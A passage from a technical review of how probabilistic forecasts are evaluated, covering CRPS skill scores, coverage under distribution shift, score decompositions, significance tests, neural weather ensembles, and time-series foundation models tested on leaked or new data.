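| Gustafsson and colleagues | Cells, wider range | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Lawal and colleagues | Hard shift, seven data sets | 95% | 96% | 60% |

Coverage mostly fell where point predictions got worse. Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in error and the loss of coverage. Under hard shift, the typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data and 5.6-fold in the heating task. If errors are normally distributed and 95% intervals keep their width, such growth would reduce coverage to 84% and 27%. Gustafsson and colleagues saw the same tendency in eleven of their twelve data sets, and the cell nuclei data were the clear exception. A rise in error can therefore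 give early warning of lost coverage, because it shows up in a few outcomes from the new setting, before there are enough to estimate coverage precisely.

The rankings of the methods agree much less. Ensembles did best on corrupted photographs. Corruption damages an image without changing its label, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to make different mistakes on damaged images. Averaging their probabilities improves accuracy and spreads the probability over more labels. But when outcomes lie beyond the training range, the networks can all be wrong at once. On the "wider range" version of the cell data, the five methods were within nine points of each other.

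Under extrapolation, a method's ranking depends on how well its built-in assumption suits the problem. Networks continue a trend, trees predict a constant, and Gaussian processes return to their prior. Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage because their prior was usually wide, but they had the lowest coverage on the air-quality data, at 71% to 72%. The winter inputs there resembled the training inputs, so there was little reason for the intervals to widen.

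## How CRPS measures forecasting skill

A mean CRPS of 1.13 °C is hard to judge on its own. It would be excellent for a temperature forecast ten days ahead and poor for one ten minutes ahead. Forecasters therefore compare it with the mean CRPS of a reference forecast for the same outcomes:

skill = 1 − (mean CRPS of the forecast) / (mean CRPS of the reference).

A skill of 0.3, or 30%, means the forecast's mean score is 30% lower than the reference's. Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the forecast did worse. *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives 1 as the skill of a perfect forecast, meaning one that is certain and right every time. When outcomes are noisy, even a forecast that states the true distribution has a skill below 1.

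### The choice of reference

In weather forecasting, the usual reference is climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes in past records. A persistence forecast assumes that the latest measurement will stay the same. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season ago, such as the temperature on the same date last year. An established model, such as a weather service's physical simulation, is usually the hardest reference to beat.

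The choice can change the skill of one and the same forecast enormously. Take the temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C and assume that it is correct, so that its mean CRPS is 1.13 °C. Suppose that temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C over the whole year and 3.5 °C around the average for the date, and that they differ from the latest measurement with a standard deviation of 3 °C. If all these distributions are normal, the results are:

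| Reference | Mean CRPS of reference | Skill of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology for the whole year | 4.51 °C | 75% |
| Same date last year, as a single value | 3.95 °C | 71% |
| Latest measurement, as a single value | 2.39 °C | 53% |
| Climatology for the date | 1.97 °C | 43% |
| Latest measurement, as a distribution | 1.69 °C | 33% |
| Established model with a standard deviation of 2.2 °C | 1.24 °C | 9% |

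Much of the 75% reflects only the difference between summer and winter. Persistence is a much stronger reference when it includes its own uncertainty. Gneiting and colleagues did this for wind speed by adding each of the 19 most recent persistence errors to the latest measurement, which gives a distribution of 19 values. They call persistence naive "yet surprisingly skilful".

Mixing places or seasons in one climatology also creates false skill. Suppose two stations have average temperatures of 0 and 10 °C, each with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If the reference is the pooled distribution of both stations, a forecaster who always gives each station's own climatology has a skill of 39%. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) cites a warning by Hamill and Juras about this effect. The paper's reference forecast for African rainfall uses past observations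 from the same place, within two days of the same calendar date.

A skill score is easier to interpret when several reference forecasts are reported. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, computes its main skill score relative to an ensemble of existing models and also reports climatology and a simple emulator. A stronger reference shortens the lead time over which a forecast counts as useful. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) describes this limit as the "forecast skill horizon", the lead time beyond which a forecast no longer beats its reference.

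Both forecasts need to be scored against the same record of what happened. Weather researchers often use a gridded reconstruction of the atmosphere as that record, and several such reconstructions exist. *HealDA* (2026) shows that a smoother reconstruction gives lower CRPS values whichever model made the forecast, and that changing the reconstruction can shift apparent skill by nearly a day of lead time. In the extreme case, using climatology as both the forecast and the record would give a CRPS of zero.

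### Harder outcomes can raise or lower skill

Averaged over all inputs, the expected CRPS of a forecast is U + D, where U is the noise that no forecaster can remove and D is the forecast's L2 distance from the truth. Climatology is a forecast too, so its expected score is U + I, where I is its own average distance from the true distribution at each input. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, use this to write

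skill = 1 − (U + D)/(U + I) = (I − D)/(U + I).

We can interpret I as the information that the inputs carry about the outcome. A forecast beats climatology only if D is smaller than I, and the highest possible skill is I/(U + I).

Suppose that the mean of the outcome varies between cases with standard deviation τ, that the noise has standard deviation σ, and that a network always predicts the right mean with a stated standard deviation of 1. Before a shift, σ and τ are both 1. The table shows two shifts that double the noise, with a climatology that matches the new conditions:

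| Conditions | Forecast's CRPS | Climatology's CRPS | Skill | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, τ = 1 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 29% | 29% |
| σ = 2, τ = 1 | 1.220 | 1.262 | 3% | 11% |
| σ = 2, τ = 4 | 1.220 | 2.523 | 52% | 55% |

Both shifts raise the raw CRPS of every forecaster, and the network is equally far from the truth after either one (0.092). But its skill falls to 3% after one shift and rises to 52% after the other, because the inputs then explain much more of the variation. If the analyst kept the old climatology as the reference, the 52% would become 59%, because the reference would also be wrong.

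*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) argues that a similar score, based on squared errors, accounts for the difficulty of the task through its reference forecast, because a more predictable quantity also has a better naive forecast. The last column shows that this is only partly true of CRPS skill. A skill of 11% is the best possible in one row and a poor result in another, so skill scores from different data sets are not directly comparable.

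### Coverage without skill, and skill without coverage

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster had close to nominal coverage, and with unlimited cases its coverage would be exactly nominal at every level. But its mean CRPS was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster. The climatological forecaster's skill is zero by definition when climatology is the reference.

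Forecasts can also beat climatology when the real value falls outside their range too often. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested eleven models that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. For each of 200 recorded scenes, they measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead in 16 generated futures and in the real one. If a model generated futures with the right probabilities, the real value would lie outside the range of all 16 in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases. It did so in 28% to 61% of cases, yet nine of the eleven models beat climatology, the best with a skill of 56%.

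### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A decomposition of the mean score separates these two properties. It is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally common groups, in which the event has probability 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster who always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half of the time, but learns nothing from the groups. The expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who states 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. One who exaggerates and states 1 and 0 scores 0.10, which splits into

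0.10 = 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25.

The 0.25 is the uncertainty, the score of the constant forecast. The 0.16 is the discrimination, the improvement that becomes possible by telling the groups apart. The 0.01 is the miscalibration, the cost of stating 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. For the mean CRPS, likewise,

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty here is the mean CRPS of always forecasting the distribution of all outcomes in the test set. With that forecast as the reference, skill equals (discrimination − miscalibration)/uncertainty. Recalibration replaces each forecast distribution with the distribution of outcomes that follow it, which can remove only the miscalibration. Improving discrimination requires a model that extracts more information from its inputs.

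The miscalibration term differs from the L2 distance to the truth. The climatological forecaster has an average distance of 0.234 from the true distributions but no miscalibration, because all of that distance comes from its lack of discrimination.

### The isotonic method

Estimating the three parts requires a recalibrated version of each forecast. For yes-or-no events, an analyst can collect all the days on which the forecaster said 30% and count how often the event happened. But whole distributions rarely repeat exactly. If every forecast is different, each has only one outcome, and recalibrating it to that outcome gives a CRPS of zero. The estimated miscalibration then equals the entire mean CRPS, whatever the forecasts were.

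Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this by assuming that a higher forecast should go with higher outcomes. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute the mean CRPS of the forecasts.
2. Compute the mean CRPS of the distribution of all test outcomes. This is the uncertainty.
3. Put the forecasts in order. One forecast counts as lower than another if its CDF is at least as high at every threshold. Forecasts whose CDFs cross have no order.
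4. Among all sets of distributions that keep this order, find the set with the lowest mean CRPS for the observed outcomes. These are the recalibrated forecasts.
5. Subtract the score in step 4 from the score in step 1 to get the miscalibration, and from the uncertainty to get the discrimination.

Suppose that a model predicts single values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C for four days, and the outcomes are 1, 4, 2 and 6 °C. The mean CRPS is the mean absolute error, 1.25 °C. Forecasting the distribution of the four outcomes every day gives a mean CRPS of 1.06 °C, which is the uncertainty. The model predicts a colder second day than third, but the second is warmer, so the recalibration method gives both days the same distribution, with probability one half on each of 2 and 4 °C. The other days get their own outcomes, 1 and 6 °C. These recalibrated forecasts have a mean CRPS of 0.25 °C. The miscalibration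 is therefore 1.00 °C (1.25 − 0.25), and the discrimination is 0.81 °C (1.06 − 0.25). Skill is −18%, although the model distinguishes cold days from warm ones fairly well.

The example also shows that the method can overfit, because it fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes that it uses for scoring. With only four days, the overfitting is severe. More cases reduce it, but only if many pairs of forecasts can be ordered. The CDFs of normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross somewhere, so almost no pairs of forecasts from a Gaussian output head could be ordered. Most of these crossings lie far out in the tails, so Arnold and colleagues compare the CDFs only over a range that contains all outcomes and nearly all of the score.

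One of their case studies concerns daily rainfall in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich in 2015 and 2016. The raw forecasts were 52 runs of weather simulations. For Frankfurt, one day ahead, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm:

0.75 = 0.34 (miscalibration) − 0.80 (discrimination) + 1.21 (uncertainty).

Skill relative to the distribution of test outcomes was 38%. With perfect recalibration it would have been 0.80/1.21, or 66%. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) calls this figure the potential skill score. Since the recalibration used the test outcomes, 66% is an optimistic estimate of the skill a correction learned from earlier years could achieve.

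The sizes of the parts also depend on the method. For the same Frankfurt forecasts, three older decompositions that avoid the problem of unique forecasts put the miscalibration at 0.08, 0.16 and 0.18 mm, compared with 0.34 mm for the isotonic method. Arnold and colleagues prove that their isotonic method never gives a smaller value than two of these three, because it compares whole distributions rather than single thresholds or quantiles. These differences matter less when one method is used to compare several forecasters. In all four cities, the mean CRPS rose at longer lead times because discrimination fell. Statistical corrections that assume a fixed distribution shape discriminated best but left more miscalibration than flexible ones.

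### One forecast, two shifts, three measures

Coverage, the L2 distance and the CRPS can disagree about which of two shifts did more damage. Suppose that a network always states N(0, 1), which was correct in testing:

| Truth | Coverage of 95% interval | L2 distance | Unavoidable noise | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 95% | 0 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| N(1, 1) | 83% | 0.271 | 0.564 | 0.835 |
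| N(0, 4) | 67% | 0.092 | 1.128 | 1.220 |

Coverage and raw CRPS are both worse under the shift to N(0, 4) than under the shift to N(1, 1), but the L2 distance is about three times as large under the shift to N(1, 1).

The CRPS is higher after the shift to N(0, 4) than after the shift to N(1, 1) only because of unavoidable noise, which accounts for 1.128 of the 1.220. Retraining the network to predict the new distribution exactly would reduce its expected CRPS by 32% after the shift to N(1, 1) but by only 8% after the shift to N(0, 4). These percentages are the retrained network's skill relative to the old network.

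Coverage and distance disagree because they depend on errors at different thresholds. The 95% interval has only two, both in the tails, where the widening does most of its harm, while the distance counts errors at all thresholds. The forecast gives a 50% probability of an outcome below zero. This is still correct after the widening, but after the move to N(1, 1) the true probability is 16%. The widening should therefore matter more to someone who sets safety margins from the interval, and the bias to someone who uses probabilities near the middle.

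Such conflicts are common in practice. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures of the quality of uncertainty estimates on 26 data sets and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same recalibrated predictions. They warn that researchers could pick whichever measure makes their method look successful. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the measure before they see the results.

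### Averaging over series of different size

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, so series with large values dominate an average. For example, a retailer's sales forecast might have a mean CRPS of 90 units for a popular product, where the reference forecast has 100, and 1 unit for a rare product, where the reference has 2. The skill is then 10% for the popular product and 50% for the rare one. Calculating skill from the average scores gives 11%, while averaging the two skills gives 30%.

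Both figures are correct. The popular product should count for more if every unit of error matters equally. Computing skill for each series first is more informative when the aim is to find a method that works for many kinds of series, although a series with a reference score close to zero can then dominate the average.

Dividing the scores case by case, however, gives the most weight to outcomes that the reference happened to predict well, and a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. Rescaling each series by a constant fixed in advance, such as its past standard deviation, avoids this problem. This rescaling doesn't help if uncertainty varies within a series. As *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* points out, the CRPS then still penalises errors more when the outcome is more uncertain.

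### Rare extremes

Suppose that a storm brings 100 mm of rain on 1% of days, that all other days are dry, and that the storms cannot be predicted. A forecaster who states the 1% chance every day has an expected CRPS of 0.99 mm, while a forecaster who always predicts no rain has an expected CRPS of 1.00 mm. This 1% difference would take about 1,600 independent days to reach two standard errors.

The usual remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which in its most common form counts only thresholds above some level u:

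∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt, for t from u upwards.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weighted score with a heat record of 40 °C and a forecast with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the weighted score is 1.45 °C, almost the same as the ordinary CRPS. If it reaches only 38 °C, the ordinary CRPS is 2.44 °C, but the weighted score is 0.60 °C. This is the penalty for a false alarm, and it is the same for every outcome below the record. The weighted score is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts that differ only below the threshold u score the same.

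Weighting removes the effect of ordinary weather, which in real data would otherwise hide the difference between the scores, but it does not make rare events less rare. In the storm example, counting only thresholds above 50 mm halves both scores and leaves the gap at 1%.

Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. A forecaster who predicts 100 mm with certainty every day of the year gets a perfect score of zero on the storm days, while the honest forecaster scores 98 mm. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gave the problem its name. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) stresses that selecting cases by their outcome also makes correct forecasts look wrong. If the truth is N(0, 1) and an analyst keeps only outcomes above 2, the correct 95% interval contains none of them.

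Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on record heat, cold and wind, and found that the ranking depended on how the forecasts were scored. The physics-based model tended to do best when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better under weighted scores that included every case. The AI models missed more records but raised fewer false alarms.

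A good weighted score can still come mainly from days without extreme events. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that an AI model's weighted score for record heat was 21% better than that of a physics-based reference, but about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record fell. The reference also became weaker for more extreme heat. It predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the old record about eight times as often as such heat occurred, which helps explain why the AI models' skill rose from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at this higher threshold. Only 28 such cases occurred. Climatology would not have worked as a reference, because a distribution built from past records gives zero probability to anything beyond them.

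### Several quantities at once

Unlike an average of separate CRPS values, the energy score takes account of how several quantities vary together. With vectors in place of single numbers, it is

E‖X − y‖ − 0.5 E‖X − X′‖.

For a single quantity, the energy score is the same as the CRPS. It can also score forecasts of a whole path over time, and Liu, Wu and colleagues use it this way for their traffic scenes.

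However, errors in dependence often change the energy score only slightly. Suppose that the temperatures at two stations are both N(0, 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and that a forecast gets each station's distribution right but treats the two as independent. The expected CRPS is as low as possible at each station, and the expected energy score is only 3% higher than that of the correct joint forecast (0.868 instead of 0.843). The error could still be serious for a power company that must meet demand in both places on the same cold morning.

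The variogram score addresses dependence more directly. For each pair of quantities, it raises the absolute difference between the two outcomes to a power p, subtracts the value expected under the forecast, and squares the result. In the two-station example with p = 0.5, ignoring the correlation raises the expected score from 0.077 to 0.182. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) found that the version with p = 0.5 outperformed the energy score in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates.

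However, adding 5 °C to the forecasts for both stations leaves the variogram score unchanged, so it can only supplement the other scores. A score that changes by a large percentage when the correlation is wrong isn't necessarily a better test, because it may also be noisier. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) studied a modified energy score that changed by a much larger percentage in this case but did not necessarily discriminate better.

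### Is the difference more than chance?

The standard error of a difference in CRPS must allow for dependence between cases. The usual method is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Let d be the difference between two forecasts' scores for the same outcome, with average d̄ over n time steps. The test statistic, in the form that Rasp and Lerch used for their temperature networks, is

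√n × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + ... + γₖ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of d, γⱼ is the covariance between values of d that are j steps apart, and k is the number of steps between forecast and outcome. The sum stops at k − 1 because the errors of ideal forecasts are independent when they are k or more steps apart. Errors closer together can be related because the forecasts overlap in time and can miss the same unexpected event. Values of the test statistic above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

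Suppose that two networks make 365 daily forecasts, each two days ahead, and that their mean scores differ by 0.07 °C. The daily score differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 °C and a correlation of 0.4 from one day to the next. Treating the days as independent gives a test statistic of 2.2 and a p-value of 0.03. Correcting for the correlation multiplies the variance of the mean difference by 1.8, which lowers the statistic to 1.7 and raises the p-value to 0.10.

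Significance tests need to account for dependence between neighbouring stations. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) first averages the score differences over all locations, which gives one number per day. Rasp and Lerch instead tested each station and allowed for dependence between stations. With 537 stations, about 27 would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, even if the two forecasts were equally good everywhere.

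*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) notes that the test compares forecasts, not the models behind them. A significant result for two trained networks doesn't show that one design is better, because retraining with new starting weights could change which network scores better. Checking this requires training each design several times.

The correction can also fail when score differences stay correlated for much longer than k steps. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that the test can then be seriously misleading, especially in comparisons with naive references. For example, climatology may be too cold for months in a warming climate. A plot of the correlation between score differences at increasing lags shows whether the correlation fades quickly enough. If it doesn't, a year of daily forecasts may amount to only a few independent comparisons.

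## CRPS and coverage in neural weather and time-series forecasting

### Scoring a global weather ensemble

A neural weather model takes an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days or more. Models that also take random numbers as input give a different forecast on every run, and a set of these forecasts, often 50, is called an ensemble. Researchers commonly train and test these models on ERA5, a reanalysis, or gridded reconstruction of past weather, that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a physical simulation.

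Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, score their ensembles in four steps:

1. Start a 50-member forecast at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC on every day of 2020, which gives 732 start times.
2. For each variable, lead time and grid point, compute the fair CRPS of the 50 values against the reanalysis value.
3. Weight each grid point by the cosine of its latitude, because grid cells shrink towards the poles. A cell at 60° north counts half as much as one at the equator.
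4. Average over grid points and start times.

The result is one score for each variable and lead time. The models forecast 84 variables, counting temperature at each pressure level separately, so ten daily lead times give 840 scores. Because the variables have different units, each score is divided by the variable's standard deviation in the training data before averaging.

### What the spread-skill ratio adds

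The CRPS alone does not tell a forecaster whether an ensemble is too narrow or too wide. The spread-skill ratio does, at least on average. Spread is the square root of the average variance among the members, and error is the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean. For M members,

spread-skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / error.

If the outcome is one more draw from the distribution that produced the M ensemble members, and that distribution has variance v, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is v + v/M. The first term comes from the outcome's own scatter and the second from averaging only M draws. The factor √(1 + 1/M) in the spread-skill ratio corrects for the second term, so a perfect ensemble has a ratio of 1. The factor is 1.01 for 50 members and 1.22 for two. A ratio below 1 means the spread is too small for the size of the errors. At a ratio of 0.8, 95% intervals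 contain only 88% of outcomes if all distributions are normal and unbiased with the same variance.

Overestimates and underestimates of spread can cancel in this ratio, as they can in marginal coverage. Suppose that calm and unsettled days are equally common, with true standard deviations of 1 °C and 3 °C, and that a forecaster always states 2.24 °C. The ratio is exactly 1, but the 95% intervals contain nearly every outcome on calm days and only 86% on unsettled days. Park and colleagues therefore also group the forecasts by spread and compare spread with error within each group. A rank histogram, the ensemble version of the PIT histogram, shows how often the outcome falls below all members, between each pair of adjacent members, and above all members.

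### Neural ensembles against the European operational ensemble

Neural weather forecasts are usually compared with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's operational ensemble of physical simulations. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained a neural ensemble model on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016. The network uses filters defined on a sphere instead of a flat map and forecasts in six-hour steps on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. The ensemble members differ because the model uses random noise fields that vary over different distances and times.

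To make neighbouring points vary together realistically, the authors added a second loss for patterns of every size, from continental waves to the smallest the grid can represent. Even 15 days ahead, the strength of these patterns stayed within about 20% of that in ERA5. They report that some other models with good scores blur small features or accumulate small-scale noise.

In tests on data from 2020 with 50 ensemble members, FourCastNet 3 had a lower CRPS than IFS-ENS and nearly matched GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. Its spread-skill ratio was close to 1. The ensemble was slightly too wide during the first day and then too narrow, after which the rank histogram gradually flattened. FourCastNet 3 produces a 15-day forecast in one minute on a single graphics processor, compared with about an hour on 96 conventional processors for one physical simulation.

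Park and colleagues give figures for two newer networks, MOSAIC and U-Cast, both on a coarser grid. MOSAIC is trained on the CRPS from the start. U-Cast is trained first to make single-valued forecasts and then briefly on the CRPS, with Monte Carlo dropout as the source of randomness. The table shows the CRPS for temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km up, and for geopotential at 500 hPa, a measure of how high that pressure level lies. "Extra task" marks a training method explained in the next part.

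| Model | Temperature (°C), 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | Geopotential (m²/s²), 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 0.370 | 0.550 | 1.343 | 24.1 | 59.3 | 263.8 |
| GenCast | 0.269 | 0.459 | 1.281 | 20.2 | 54.3 | 253.6 |
| NeuralGCM (part physics, part network) | 0.333 | 0.497 | 1.293 | 22.9 | 54.9 | 253.4 |
| MOSAIC | 0.300 | 0.480 | 1.303 | 22.7 | 58.3 | 261.0 |
| MOSAIC, extra task | 0.290 | 0.467 | 1.290 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 257.6 |
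| U-Cast | 0.281 | 0.480 | 1.326 | 20.4 | 56.1 | 260.1 |
| U-Cast, extra task | 0.280 | 0.475 | 1.314 | 20.4 | 56.1 | 259.5 |

All the neural models beat IFS-ENS in every column, but their advantage shrinks at longer lead times. GenCast's skill relative to IFS-ENS for temperature falls from 27% at one day to 5% at ten days. The systems in the top three rows are only roughly comparable with MOSAIC and U-Cast, because they differ in resolution and other settings.

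### From ERA5 to the operational analysis

Neural models tested on ERA5 have one unrealistic advantage. ERA5 is not available in real time (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*), so a forecast that starts from it uses information that a working forecaster would not have. Park and colleagues therefore started MOSAIC networks trained on ERA5 from ECMWF's operational analysis, without retraining them. This analysis is the estimate of the atmosphere from which the centre's high-resolution forecast, HRES, begins. They also scored the forecasts against this analysis.

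They compared ordinary CRPS training with training on an extra task. In the extra task, the network receives the current weather and a noisy copy of the future weather:

noisy future = (1 − t) × true future + t × random noise.

For each training example, t is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network produces two possible futures, and the loss is their fair CRPS against the true one. At t = 1 the noisy copy contains no information, so the task is ordinary forecasting. Actual forecasts use only t = 1 and need one pass through the network per step.

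The idea came from overfitting in ordinary CRPS training. When networks forecast three or five days ahead in a single step, the held-out score first improved and then got worse while the training loss kept falling. In the three-day case, which the authors followed in detail, the spread-skill ratio dropped well below 1. The extra task reduced this overfitting. For a three-day step with the FourCastNet 3 design, training only at t = 1 lowered the test CRPS by 0.5%, and using the whole range of t lowered it by 8.1%. For 12-hour steps the gain was just 0.1%. The authors suggest that the easier examples act as regularisation, but they have no theory that guarantees a benefit.

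The next table shows how the results changed when the MOSAIC networks moved from ERA5 to the operational analysis. The first two columns are averages over all variables and lead times. The last two give the number of combinations of variable and lead time, out of 190, in which the network had a lower CRPS than IFS-ENS.

| Training | Rise in CRPS | Rise in the ratio's distance from 1 | Better than IFS-ENS on ERA5 | Better on the operational analysis |
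|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 3.1% | 0.017 | 189 | 111 |
| With the extra task | 2.6% | 0.007 | 190 | 165 |

A 3% rise in CRPS could reverse so many comparisons because the original leads were often small. At ten days, ordinary MOSAIC led IFS-ENS by 3.0% for temperature and 1.1% for geopotential. The switch may also have helped IFS-ENS because the same centre produces both IFS-ENS and the operational analysis.

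After the switch, the network with the extra task had a lower CRPS than the ordinary one in all 190 combinations. This is limited evidence of robustness, because it also had a lower CRPS in all 190 on ERA5. For the three variables with published scores at one, three and ten days, its advantage on ERA5 was between 0.7% and 3.5%. Its score worsened by 2.6% after the switch, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary network, which suggests that it copes better with the shift, but retraining both networks from new starting weights could change a gap this small. The 190 combinations are also far from independent, since neighbouring variables and lead times share many errors.

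This shift is mild because both tests cover the same year's weather and ECMWF produced both estimates of the atmosphere. A new climate, or a year with unprecedented weather, could be a much larger shift.

### Record-breaking weather and later years

Biegert et al. and Van Velthoven et al. found that the case for using neural models to forecast record-breaking weather depends on whether the score counts only observed records or every case. Another test is whether a model keeps its skill in years after its training data end.

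FitzRoy forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. Sener and colleagues tested it on the period from August 2024 onwards, after its training data ended. Its rain probabilities were close to the observed frequencies at four thresholds from light to heavy rain. The calibration curves include only groups of at least 1,000 forecasts with similar probabilities, so they don't show whether the rarest warnings are reliable.

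The paper also describes seven storms and floods. In July 2025, more than 300 mm of rain fell on the Texas Hill Country. FitzRoy had indicated extreme totals 19 hours ahead, though it slightly overpredicted the amount. In July 2026, about two years after the end of the training data, more than 200 mm fell in less than 12 hours in Missouri. FitzRoy predicted a narrow band of similar intensity, with some errors in location, while the operational models underpredicted the rain, misplaced it, or both. These cases are encouraging, but they were selected by their outcome, which favours models that often predict heavy rain. FitzRoy predicted heavy rain only slightly too often over the whole test period, so overprediction is less likely to explain its success in these cases. It also receives forecasts from an operational blend of other models as input, so its success depends partly on physical simulation.

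Park and colleagues examined forecasts of Hurricane Ian, which occurred in 2022, nearly five years after their training data end. At a lead time of five days, the extra task reduced the error in the ensemble's average storm position from 189 to 55 km for MOSAIC, but only from 245 to 210 km for U-Cast. The gains differ so much between the two models that little can be concluded from one storm.

None of these periods is far from the training years in climate terms. FourCastNet 3's developers trained it on data up to 2016, fine-tuned it on the years from 2012 to reduce the effect of any drift, and tested it on data from 2020. Good scores after two to five years are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a climate several degrees warmer. Moving to another region is a harder test. When Malinin and colleagues tested temperature predictions in snowy and polar climates in a different season,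 the typical error grew by more than half, though their models were boosted trees rather than neural networks.

### Zero-shot forecasting and leaked test data

Developers train a time-series foundation model once on a large collection of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity demand. In zero-shot forecasting, users apply the model to their own series without further training. Each new series can differ from the training collection, so a zero-shot benchmark is in effect always a test under distribution shift. The shift is milder than in many earlier examples because the model receives the recent history of the new series and can use it to estimate the series' level and daily pattern.

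A forecasting test loses its value if the test series was in the model's training data. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a popular test on hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, in late 2014. A public training collection used for many models, including their own t0-alpha, contained the series twice. They repeated the test on data from late 2024, after all the real series in that collection end.

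The mean absolute error of t0-alpha rose from 144 to 380 megawatts. Demand was also harder to predict in 2024, since the error of a forecast that repeats the previous day rose from 331 to 615 megawatts. Relative to that forecast, t0-alpha's skill fell from 56% to 38%. All seven foundation models that took both tests lost skill on this measure, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. Leaked data and a change in how demand behaves may each explain some of the loss, but the two tests can't separate their effects. In both tests, most of the models also received the actual temperature of the day they were forecasting, which no user would know in advance.

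Benchmarks deal with leaked test data in different ways. fev-bench has developers declare which test series their model was trained on, and replaces its results on those series with the results of a fixed older model. This lowered t0-alpha's skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. TIME uses 50 new data sets from 2020 to 2025, chosen to avoid overlap with public training collections. Meyer and colleagues list 13 foundation models for both TIME and the older GIFT-Eval benchmark. Relative to a simple seasonal forecast, all 13 had a worse CRPS on TIME than on GIFT-Eval. For t0-alpha, the ratio of its CRPS to the seasonal forecast's was 0.494 on GIFT-Eval and 0.572 on TIME. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so leakage may not be the reason.

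### The first broad study of calibration

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models with two baselines trained separately on each data set, ARIMA (a classical linear model) and N-BEATS (a neural network). The six data sets covered product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. To the researchers' knowledge, two of the five foundation models had been trained on the sales data, and none had been trained on the other data sets.

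The main measure is the calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between each of the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. The foundation models had errors close to or below 0.05 on every data set except patents, where all methods did badly. Both baselines were worse calibrated overall, usually because their intervals were too wide.

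Forecasts with a calibration error of 0.05 can have very different faults. If outcomes are normal, a forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation 28% too small has an error of about 0.05, and its 80% intervals contain only 64% of outcomes. A forecast with the right standard deviation but a bias of 0.16 standard deviations has about the same error, but its 80% intervals contain 79% of outcomes. Adler and colleagues therefore also report the average difference between nominal and observed coverage at four levels. Outside the patents data, this difference showed no consistent tendency towards intervals that were too narrow or too wide.

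Long forecasts were an exception. Many models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so they must use their own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. All of the models that did this were overconfident at long range. In one version, which continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points below the nominal level when the model advanced 16 or 32 steps at a time. Continuing the forecast along many random paths worked better, as did using models that predict the whole period in one pass.

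The form of the output mattered less. With new final layers attached to the same trained networks, quantiles, Student's t distributions and mixtures had similar calibration, but normal distributions were consistently too wide. The study did not vary the amount of shift and leaves its effect on calibration for later work.

### How averaging hides calibration errors

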